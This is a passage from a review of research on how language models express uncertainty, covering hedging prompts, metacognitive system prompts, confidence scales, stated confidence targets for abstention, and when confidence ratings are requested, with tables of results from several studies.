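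Liu and colleagues then added more structure to the plainest request. They tested 12 strategies on five models, using three sets of factual questions. The strategies included worked examples, a list of steps, a review of the first answer, a promised reward and the image of a light bulb that dims with doubt. Worked examples with written-out reasoning raised all five models' scores, by 0.02 to 0.08. Some other strategies helped one model and hurt another. Reviewing and revising the answer raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.64 but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 0.58 to 0.53. The comparisons somewhat favor the structured strategies because, for most of those strategies, Liu and colleagues tried 5 to 10 wordings and reported the one with the best average on the same models and datasets.

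One of the 12 strategies gave the model a "shy and bashful" personality and told it to be cautious, which is the most direct push towards hedging everything. It lowered the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini and raised only that of Qwen2.5 7B, even though the calculation above suggests that hedging everything could raise scores. So a general instruction to sound timid doesn't reliably raise the score, although the models may not have followed it uniformly.

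Fact-and-Reflection, a prompt that has the model state relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, did much worse. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, it lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.21. Across four models and four datasets, scores fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.17 and 0.29. Liu and colleagues conclude that a method designed to improve calibration can harm faithfulness.

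Some of the drop may come from a change in how self-consistency was distributed, though, rather than from worse hedges. If self-consistency were spread evenly, even the most misleading wording would score about 0.25, but 14 of the 16 results are below that. Scores this low suggest that many of the ten bins were empty or nearly empty.

### Prompts about metacognition

Liu and colleagues got their best results with strategies based on metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write three types of system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question). The first type instructs the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. The second describes the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning that it can accurately detect how confident it is and put this into words. The third combines that description with a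 list of 17 hedging phrases and a number for each, from "almost certain" at 0.92 to "almost no chance" at 0.07. They added each type to the plainest free-form request.

Fourteen models received the combined type on all 10 datasets. Their average scores rose to between 0.63 and 0.69, a gain of 0.07 to 0.24 over the free-form request alone, while accuracy changed little for most models. Tulu 3 70B, which started from the lowest score, had the largest relative improvement, at 61%. Gemini's average gain of 0.12 came largely from one dataset, HaluEval, where its score rose from 0.00 to 0.68. Its average gain on the other nine datasets was 0.06.

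A smaller experiment on PopQA tested the phrase list separately from the metacognitive description. The ranges in the table cover the two models that wrote the prompts.

| Added to the free-form request | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Detailed hedging instructions with the phrase list | 0.66–0.67 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68–0.69 |
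| Metacognitive description | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.72–0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63–0.64 | 0.72–0.74 |

The detailed instructions alone account for about half of the full gain for Gemini and between 64% and 78% for the other three models. Adding the metacognitive description raises the score by another 0.04 to 0.07, and Liu and colleagues call the description crucial because of this increase. But the description also does well without the instructions, and for Llama it achieves the full gain. The two additions seem to have largely the same effect, so their separate gains can't simply be added together.

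It is hard to say what produces a metacognitive prompt's effect. A typical one asserts that the model knows its own confidence, but it also includes lengthy instructions to make that confidence an integral part of every answer, which amount to detailed instructions for hedging. The experiment also had no control with a long system prompt about something else, which would have shown how much any added text contributes.

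Unlike a model given only a free-form request, a model given the phrase list sees part of the scale used to score it. The list's numbers come from a survey of how people interpret such phrases, and they are nearly identical to the values in the worked examples that guide Gemini's decisiveness ratings. "Probably" is 0.687 in the list and 0.689 in the examples, and "little chance" is 0.129 in both. If these values reflect how people read hedges, giving them to the model is a sensible way to improve communication, but it makes the comparison a poor test of whether the model has become better at judging its own uncertainty.

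People also preferred the structured prompt. Three graduate students in language processing compared replies to the combined prompt and the free-form request on 120 items, and chose the combined prompt 83% of the time. They saw three replies from each version, so they could notice when answers changed. They were told to ignore correctness and choose the version that conveyed uncertainty more helpfully and reliably, and they agreed closely with one another. This is good evidence that informed readers like the hedges the prompt produces. It doesn't show how much the metacognitive description and the phrase list each contributed, because the students never compared those two.

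### Do the hedges follow the model's confidence?

None of the 14 averages for the combined prompt exceeds 0.69, so in the idealized calculation, a model that hedged every answer with "probably" would score higher than all of them. The calculation is only a guide, because real self-consistency is not spread evenly. Still, these scores alone can't rule out that the prompts work mainly by making models hedge more, regardless of the answer.

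Rank correlation could settle this, because it measures whether more decisive answers are also more self-consistent and is not affected by the overall level. Liu and colleagues report such correlations only for the first experiment, which included a condition with no request and four with free-form requests. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation was not distinguishable from zero. They report no correlations for the metacognitive prompts in the main text or the appendices.

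Even the correlations they report compare averages over whole datasets, which can differ greatly from the pattern for individual answers. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with token confidence. Averages for each combination of task, model and prompt had a correlation of 0.48, but the average correlation among individual answers was only 0.135. Changing the prompt mostly shifted the distribution of the ratings. For example, opening with criticism or approval could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to token confidence.

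Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested hedges more leniently. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, so they defined each phrase by how the model used it. If a model's sentences containing "perhaps" have an average self-consistency of 0.8, then "perhaps" means 0.8 for that model on that task. They applied this to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

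These meanings were fairly stable within one task. GPT-5's phrases predicted the self-consistency of new sentences with an average error of 0.11, but the error grew to 0.26 on a different task. The phrases also had very similar meanings, so the choice between them carried little information. For most models, the phrases stayed in roughly the same order from task to task, but largely because the analysis counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When that category was removed, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. Of the five models whose figures appear in the main text, only the small Qwen3 1.7B still had a stable ranking. For the other four, the presence or absence of a hedge is more informative than its wording.

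Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive system prompt on four models, and it brought the phrases even closer together in all of them. They measured the spread as the standard deviation of the phrases' meanings divided by the mean. For Llama 3.1 8B, this fell from 0.29 to 0.13. In the MetaFaith experiments, a similar prompt had raised the same model's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.67. A model's faithfulness score can therefore improve while its hedges distinguish less between firm and shaky answers. We would expect this if the prompt spreads hedges more evenly, but a direct test would need the rank correlations for individual answers.

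*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that estimates confidence separately, instead of relying on the model's own hedges, and then rewrites the reply with a suitable hedge. The system outperformed prompt-based methods across the models and benchmarks tested. Its most robust source of confidence was agreement among repeated answers, but measuring this requires many more model calls than a hedging instruction.

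### The same phrase in a model's reply and in a person's

Even a model that uses uncertainty phrases consistently may mislead people who understand them differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected average human interpretations of 115 phrases from earlier psychological research. They then fitted a second set of values to models' replies, choosing those that best predicted whether an answer was right. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

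| Phrase | Value for people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

A reader who took GPT-4o's "very likely" at face value would trust its answers far too much, whereas answers marked "I think" were correct slightly more often than the phrase suggests. The individual numbers may be unreliable because the fit used only 300 questions per dataset, and the value of exactly zero for "likely" probably reflects a handful of wrong answers. Duan and colleagues note that values for rare phrases are unstable, and they smooth the fit by pulling the values of similarly worded phrases together.

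The fitted values also worked better on new questions, which makes the overall mismatch more convincing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the human values gave GPT-4o's hedges an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. The fitted values raised it to about 0.6 with no change to the replies. A poor result for hedging can therefore come from the values assigned to the hedges as well as from the hedges themselves. Values fitted to one model also carried over fairly well to others on SciQ, with AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72. However, fitting them requires answers that someone has already marked, and the prompt was itself structured, with a list of uncertainty phrases and five worked examples.

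### Words compared with numbers

In the largest direct comparison of hedges and numbers, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Another model converted the wording of each reply into an uncertainty score. These scores were better calibrated (lower ECE) and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (higher AUROC) than either the models' stated numbers or their token confidence.

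A single prompt asked for brief reasoning, a number and hedged language. Because the number and the hedged language concern the same answer, a difference between them can't come from a change in accuracy. But having to give one may change the other, so the result doesn't show how a free-form request would compare with a request for only a number in separate conversations.

Small models also benefited from the way replies were scored. They often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judging model tended to rate such replies as highly uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, which raised AUROC. Tao and colleagues note that this increase reflects failures to follow instructions, not a better sense of uncertainty. The scoring doesn't explain the lower ECE of larger models, which follow the format better. Their advantage when expressing uncertainty in words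 is consistent with the earlier finding that one model wrongly expressed certainty far more often in numbers than in sentences.

A model's words and numbers also may not match. Liu and colleagues replaced self-consistency with the number from a bare numeric request and recalculated cMFG on PopQA for four models. The scores were between 0.11 and 0.37, which they interpreted as poor agreement. The same problem with bins probably explains part of this result. Stated numbers cluster near the top of the scale, so most bins contain few answers or none, and the score would be low even if the words and numbers matched well.

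### How readers respond

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides the main early evidence on readers. It studied models available in 2023. When not asked to express confidence or doubt, the models did so in only 5% of their answers. When asked, they chose confident phrases more often than doubtful ones. Confident answers were right only 53% of the time, but the phrases were still informative, because hedged answers were right 32% of the time. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

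Zhou and colleagues then showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, together with the opening words of a model's answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. About 90% of the time, they relied on answers that began with a phrase like "I'm certain it's", and they relied on plain statements just as often. When the answer began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, maybe", they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

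The result therefore supports giving unhedged answers full marks for decisiveness, because a plain statement is not neutral. It also shows a practical drawback of uniform hedging. If readers check nine in ten hedged answers, they will check nearly everything from a model that always hedges, including the answers it reliably gets right.

The reluctance to hedge seems to come partly from training, so a request to hedge works against what the model has learned. Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, a program trained on people's preferences to score a language model's replies during training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. In the preference data, people also chose hedged texts somewhat less often than plain ones.

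In another experiment, other participants answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on the model. When the model's confidence phrases always matched whether it was correct, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident but wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and made the right choice only 86% of the time in the rounds where the phrases were accurate. A third group instead saw five correct answers with needless hedges, and it recovered almost completely, to 98%.

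## The wording of the request: scale, terms, tone and stakes

Most structured prompts ask for a rating instead of a hedge. The prompt writer has to choose a scale and a name for what the model is rating, and may add instructions about tone or about the cost of a wrong answer. Any of these choices can change the confidence a model reports.

### Numerical scales

Most prompts use a scale from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. Dai and Wang, who documented the clustering on high round numbers, also tested whether a different scale would help. Their prompt asked for an answer and then a whole-number confidence rating, from no confidence at the bottom of the scale to absolute certainty at the top. They tried five scales that started at 0, three that started higher and ended at 100, and five irregular ranges such as 14 to 86. They converted every rating to a value between 0 and 1 before scoring it.

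They compared the scales by meta-d′, a measure of discrimination from psychology. It splits the confidences into high and low at some cutoff, then compares the share of right answers with high confidence, $H$, to the share of wrong answers with high confidence, $F$:

$$\text{meta-}d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Meta-d′ is about 1 if 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers get high confidence, and 0 if the two shares are equal.

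| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The 0–20 scale did best for all seven models in this comparison, and 0–5 did worst. The advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 was small, at 0.03 to 0.12. If 20% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers get high confidence, raising meta-d′ from 1.84 to 1.92 increases the share of its right answers that get high confidence from 84% to 86%.

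A 0–20 scale has 21 steps, each equal to five points on a 0–100 scale. Models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly give multiples of five anyway, so the shorter scale loses almost no detail. Dai and Wang suggest that numbers such as 90 and 95 are common in training text, and that a 0–20 scale offers fewer such numbers. In two open models, multiples of five accounted for 92% to 94% of the probability among the most likely tokens on the 0–100 scale, but only 67% to 70% on the 0–20 scale.

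The result depends partly on how Dai and Wang scored it, with cutoffs at 0.9 and 0.95 after conversion. With the lower cutoff, 19 out of 20 counts as high confidence but 9 out of 10 does not, so the scales differ in which scores count as high as well as in how models use them. AUROC would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on a single cutoff, but they did not use it to compare the scales.

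The 0–20 scale also improved ECE, but that gain nearly disappears with different bins. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each bin held the same number of answers. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern. The 0–20 scale is a reasonable default, but there is little reason to expect it to fix a badly overconfident model.

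Unusual ranges hurt more than the 0–20 scale helped. Starting the scale at 20 changed little, but starting it at 60 lowered meta-d′ for every model, including GPT-5.2, which fell from 1.84 to 1.38. The models kept giving numbers near 100 instead of spreading their replies over the new range. A reply of 95 means 95% on the usual scale but 87.5% on a scale from 60 to 100, so a model that still writes "95" is reporting lower confidence. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range. Even replacing 0–100 with 0–97 lowered meta-d′ slightly for all six models tested.

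### Scales made of phrases

A prompt can offer a fixed list of phrases instead of numbers. The ten-class prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives a probability range for each phrase. If a prompt gives no ranges, the researcher has to assign each phrase a number afterwards.

One way to assign a probability to a phrase such as "fairly confident" is to ask people what probability they think it means and average their answers. Another is to measure how often a model is right when it uses the phrase. If 62 of 100 answers labeled "fairly confident" are right, the phrase is assigned 62% for that model. The two methods can give very different values, as in the earlier results for GPT-4o. Survey averages are better for judging whether a model will mislead its readers, while measured accuracy is better when a program has to decide which answers to check.

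A calibration test is circular if it assigns a number to a label such as "fairly confident" using the model's accuracy on the same answers it tests. Suppose 62 of 100 answers labelled "fairly confident" are correct. The label is then given a value of 62%, which equals the accuracy, so the calibration error is zero whatever the model does. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, noticed this flaw in their own scoring and replaced the measured values with a fixed number for each label. Setting the values on one set of answers and testing them on another also avoids the problem.

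Researchers sometimes simply choose which number each verbal label stands for. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) mapped five labels from "very low" to "very high" to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so a model can't express more than 90% confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time would have an ECE of 0.10 if it always chose the top label, but 0.20 if it always said 100%. The labels would seem to improve its calibration even though it gave the most confident answer available both times.

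### Seventeen prompts compared

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test of the separate parts of a confidence prompt, trying 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 sets of questions about science, common sense, logic, trivia and popular misconceptions. Seven of the prompts came from Tian and colleagues and from Xiong and colleagues. The other ten varied the scale, the name for what the model rates (such as a "confidence score" or the "probability" that the answer was correct), the length of the explanation and the number of worked examples. The longer explanation told the model to consider the task's difficulty and how much it knew about the subject.

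The best prompt depended on model size. For models with seven or eight billion parameters, asking for the probability that the answer was correct helped most. Adding examples, asking for several guesses or combining several techniques made their confidence much less reliable. Larger models benefited from these additions and did best with a combined prompt, which asked for a "best guess" and its probability, included the longer explanation and gave five examples. With this prompt, the large models had an average ECE of 0.07. Across all the prompts, models with at least 70 billion parameters averaged about 0.10. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size at which complex prompts start to help may be different today.

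The experiment also helps explain an early disagreement. Tian and colleagues had found stated confidence fairly well calibrated, while Xiong and colleagues had found it poorly calibrated. Yang and colleagues gave both groups' simplest prompts to the same models. The Tian prompt asks for a best guess and a probability from 0 to 1, and the Xiong prompt asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The Tian prompt produced better calibrated numbers, especially with large models. Since both prompts ask for a number without further structure, an elaborate prompt could be better calibrated than one and worse than the other.

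The five examples in the combined prompt may account for part of its success. Their confidences are 47%, 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%, which shows the model that low numbers are acceptable. When Zhang and colleagues searched for good example scores in their own experiments, they found that identical scores made a model's ratings cluster together and very high scores raised them. Both reduced the useful variation in the ratings. Slightly different scores worked better than identical ones.

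Models may also copy the examples they are given. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest model they tested, with two billion parameters, often repeated a confidence from the prompt. They discarded such replies for every model and left the smallest model out of their main comparison. This rule also removes replies in which a model arrived at the prompt's 47% by itself, but that number is unusual enough that few such replies should be lost.

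The combined prompt seems to help mostly by lowering confidence overall. Yang and colleagues split the Brier score into parts and found that the prompt only marginally raised resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. For GPT-4o, though, it visibly separated the confidences of right and wrong answers, so it did more than lower them all uniformly.

### One model, three formats

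If a model has a stable sense of how sure it is, different formats should rank its answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on factual questions and mathematics problems, using five Qwen2.5 models of up to seven billion parameters. They set the pass mark in advance, requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

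In the first format, the model was asked for a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it could choose from five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it could answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

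All three pairs were far off. The numbers were of little use for ranking, because 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. In the third format, answering gains points on average when the chance of being right is above two thirds. For a model that really was 90% confident, the expected gain from answering would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given a number of at least 90.

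The pass mark was demanding for the answer-or-pass format because a choice between two actions can't reproduce a detailed ranking. If a model passes on a quarter of the questions, the highest possible correlation with a ranking that has no ties is 0.75. But this limit doesn't explain correlations near zero, and the number and the labels, which involve no two-way choice, had a correlation of only 0.126. The formats also differ much more than paraphrases of a single question do, so the result is weak evidence about small changes in wording. But it does show that for small models like these, a confidence score has little meaning apart from the format that produced it.

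### Instructions about tone

Some prompts tell a model to be cautious or confident. An instruction to be cautious might only lower every confidence number the model states, which would help calibration but not discrimination. Few studies seem to have tested this directly. In Liu and colleagues' hedging experiments, a timid personality did not reliably make hedges more faithful. Dai and Wang found that telling GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster hardly changed how well its confidence separated right from wrong answers.

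Opening a prompt with criticism or approval can raise a model's stated confidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text raises it too. All three weakened the correlation between stated confidence and token confidence. Since irrelevant text had a similar effect, the emotional content may not have mattered, and any unexpected text at the start of a prompt might do the same. Zhang and colleagues also asked models to report the probabilities in their final layer, where the next token is chosen, but this did not significantly improve the match. A method called SteerConf uses such shifts in confidence by asking the same question in several tones and combining the replies.

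### Confidence targets and penalties

A prompt can also state what a wrong answer costs and leave the model to decide whether to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding an explicit confidence target, $t$, to each question in a benchmark. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

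$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model that wants the highest score should follow the instruction. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but that would put the break-even point at 67%.)

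Some human exams deduct points for wrong answers in this way, as the American SAT used to. The paper's main argument for stating the target is fairness. If a benchmark hides its penalty, a cautious model scores better than a bold one only when the penalty is large, and neither model is told how large it is. If the target is stated, one model can do best at every level by comparing its confidence with the target.

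A single reply shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below the target. In the Olympics example, a model with 70% confidence in St. Louis should answer when the target is 50% and decline when it is 75%. Asking at several targets would show what range the model's confidence falls in, if the model follows the rule.

### Do models follow a stated target?

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on open models. The main experiments gave short factual questions to 12 versions of models with three to eight billion parameters. The prompts used a later form of the scoring rule, which gives $t$ points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying every score in the original rule by $1-t$ and then adding $t$ gives these scores, so the best decision is the same.

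As the target rose from 50% to 90%, the average share of questions on which the models abstained fell from 24% to 19%, although a higher target should make a model abstain more. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or with "I abstain". Abstention rose to 93% for a target of 50% and 92% for a target of 90%, so it still barely depended on the target.

Changing the wording had much larger effects than changing the target. The table shows average abstention for prompts with a 75% target and prompts with no target.

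| Added to the question | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| The rule, followed by "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91 |
| The same reply instruction without the rule | 54 |
| "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'", without the rule | 55 |
| The rule reworded to ask for "I don't know", with the points spelled out | 35 |
| The rule stated as a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer | 24 |
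| The rule in its standard wording | 20 |
| A plain instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10 |
| The standard rule and a request to keep the reply short | 9 |

Simple permission to say "I don't know" produced more abstention than any version of the 75% rule that lacked the "I abstain" line. If a model abstains more after a target is added to its prompt, that is therefore weak evidence that it is using the target, since it may only be reacting to the mention of abstaining. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own design, which uses a single target of 90% and a penalty of 9 points. With only one target, the design can't distinguish a response to the number from a response to the reminder that declining is allowed.

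Moon also checked individual questions for contradictions. A model whose confidence in an answer doesn't change can't sensibly decline to answer at a target of 50% but answer at 90%. With the standard wording, this kind of contradiction appeared on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one model. Some of these reversals might be noise, or the target itself might change how confident the model is. The "I abstain" line eliminated nearly all the reversals, but mainly because the models then abstained on almost every question.

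Models might have trouble because they lack a usable estimate of their confidence, so Moon supplied one. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At stated probabilities between 60% and 85%, the rule requires a model to answer when the target is 50% and to abstain when it is 90%. Models were scored on how much their decisions changed between the two targets, with 1 meaning that a model followed the rule and 0 that it ignored it. The average score was 0.037. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer, so seeing a real answer seems to make the rule harder to apply. Some models weighed their own opinion of the answer as well as the stated probability.

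Larger models do somewhat better. With the probability supplied, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.46 on the same measure. On ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, however, raising the target from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only about 3 points. Moon also summarizes a test of four frontier models by the researchers who proposed the targets. All four abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% they still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong, and each scored worse than a model that never answered.

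In other tests, models responded only partly or weakly to stated stakes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models penalties of up to 100 points, and at 100 points answering makes sense only above 99% confidence. Moon's review counts this among the studies in which stated stakes changed abstention only partly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied only the size of the penalty in the prompt, and abstention barely changed. Models can also be too cautious. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, although the questions had four options and even a blind guess would have been right 25% of the time.

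Some penalties are too small to be a good test of whether models respond to stakes. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions without telling the models, so abstaining was always best. A right answer was worth 4 points and a wrong one cost 0.5, 1 or 2. With a reward $r$ and a penalty $\lambda$, answering raises the expected score when the probability of being right, $p$, is above $\lambda/(r+\lambda)$, which is 11%, 20% and 33% for these three penalties. A model that believed one of the three remaining options was right could therefore guess at random without expecting to lose points. An instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty, but the penalties gave a model little reason to change its behavior.

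### Applying the threshold outside the model

Because a model may ignore a target in the prompt, a program can apply it instead. The program collects an answer and a confidence, then withholds the answer if the confidence is too low, so a higher target never leads to more answers. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its finished answer was correct, then used marked answers to correct the resulting token confidence. At a target of 50%, this method let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of them were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7% of questions and were right on 82% of those. Measured against never answering, the program gained nearly four times as many points as the "I abstain" line, mostly because it let through many more answers. At a target of 75%, the difference between the methods was too small to be clear.

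The external threshold also depends on having suitable answers marked right or wrong. Moon fitted the correction on general trivia and applied it to the more obscure questions of PopQA, where it let through too many wrong answers. At a target of 75%, it did worse than both the "I abstain" line and never answering.

Models can also be trained to follow confidence targets, but early attempts had limited success. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method failed to produce different behavior at different targets, and proposes a new one. Moon trained a seven-billion-parameter model on targets of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% target but only 17% at 30%, a less strict target it had not seen in training. A version trained on four targets answered fewer questions as the target rose, but adding one line that asked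 for a short reply made it answer 93% of questions at a target of 75%.

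## When the question is asked, and about whose answer

A program that withholds doubtful answers needs a confidence rating for every answer. It can request the rating before the model does any work, in the same reply as the answer, in a later turn, or in a separate conversation. This choice determines what information the model can use to produce the rating.

| When the model gives its rating | What the rating can depend on |
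|---|---|
| Before any work | The question alone |
| In the same reply, before the answer | The question, and the instruction to answer it next |
| In the same reply, after the answer | The question, any written reasoning and the answer |
| In a later turn | The same text, now marked as the model's own |
| In a separate conversation | Whatever the new prompt copies over |

### Two different probabilities

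A rating given before the answer estimates whether the model will solve the question. A rating given afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two probabilities as

$$p_{\text{question}}=P(c=1\mid x),\qquad p_{\text{answer}}=P(c=1\mid x,z,\hat y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the model's written reasoning, $\hat y$ is its answer, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is right.

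The imaginary model names St. Louis, the correct answer, in 65 runs out of 100, Chicago in 30 and some other city in 5. Before it answers, the correct rating is 65%, because that is its chance of answering correctly. Once it has answered "Chicago", 65% is far too high. $p_{\text{question}}$ is the average of $p_{\text{answer}}$ over all the replies the model might give. Ratings of 80% for St. Louis, 40% for Chicago and 20% for other cities would therefore be consistent with the 65% rating before the answer, since 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.65.

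Those later ratings also rank the right answer above the wrong ones. An early rating can't do this within a single question because it gives every possible answer the same 65%. It can only separate easy questions from hard ones, which is enough for deciding whether to search for the answer or use a stronger model before starting a long attempt. Deciding whether to trust a finished answer requires $p_{\text{answer}}$.

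Reasoning models write out long working before their visible reply, so a model asked to begin its reply with a confidence rating may still give that rating after most of the work. Finlay and colleagues trained their models to write one rating before the working starts and another after the answer.

CALIBER is a training method. In its main results, the closest comparison to plain prompting is a pair of models that had learned only the required output format. Learning the format alone didn't make their confidence ratings useful. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, both models were right about three quarters of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.208 and an AUROC of 0.64, and the 30-billion-parameter model had 0.137 and 0.61. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the larger model was right only 3.6% of the time, and its ECE of 0.887 implies an average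 confidence of about 92%.

Training did much better and also gave some support to the distinction between the two probabilities. CALIBER trains the early rating to match the model's success rate over several attempts, and the late rating to match whether the one answer is right. When Finlay and colleagues swapped these targets, the late rating's ECE worsened in all six tests outside mathematics. In mathematics, it worsened for the larger model but improved slightly for the smaller one.

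### Ratings before and after answering

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested both ratings on the same answers, using only prompts. One request showed GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 a question and asked how likely the model was to solve it, with an instruction not to try. Another request asked for the solution, without mentioning confidence. A final request showed the model its answer and asked for the probability that it was correct.

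| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

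The clearest gain was Claude's on mathematics, where its early ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance and its later ratings did so quite well. GPT-5.4's gains in AUROC were all smaller than the margins of error. Neither model's calibration changed much on trivia. On logic puzzles, Claude's later ratings were worse by both measures.

An earlier paper, Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), gives the same two models' scores for trivia, mathematics and logic. After rounding, they match the table except for two ECE scores on the logic puzzles. GPT-5.4's early score is 0.38 instead of 0.483, and Claude's later score is 0.27 instead of 0.472. Claude's calibration on logic therefore improves after it answers in Kale's results, but gets much worse in the table. The AUROC figures agree, so the drop in Claude's discrimination on logic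 is more dependable than the change in its calibration.

The earlier paper also tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. AUROC rose in all 15 combinations of model and subject, but only by 0.02 to 0.08. ECE fell in 14 and stayed the same in one. The prompts differed in content as well as timing, since only the early one included instructions to consider the number of steps and what might go wrong.

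Early ratings are also less well calibrated than they could be. Kale trained simple classifiers on the open models' internal activations at the moment of the early rating. The classifiers' ECE was lower than that of the stated ratings by 0.18 on factual questions, 0.20 on logic and only 0.01 on mathematics. For factual and logic questions, the activations therefore contained information about the models' chances of being right that the stated ratings did not reflect.

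### A rating and a solution in one prompt

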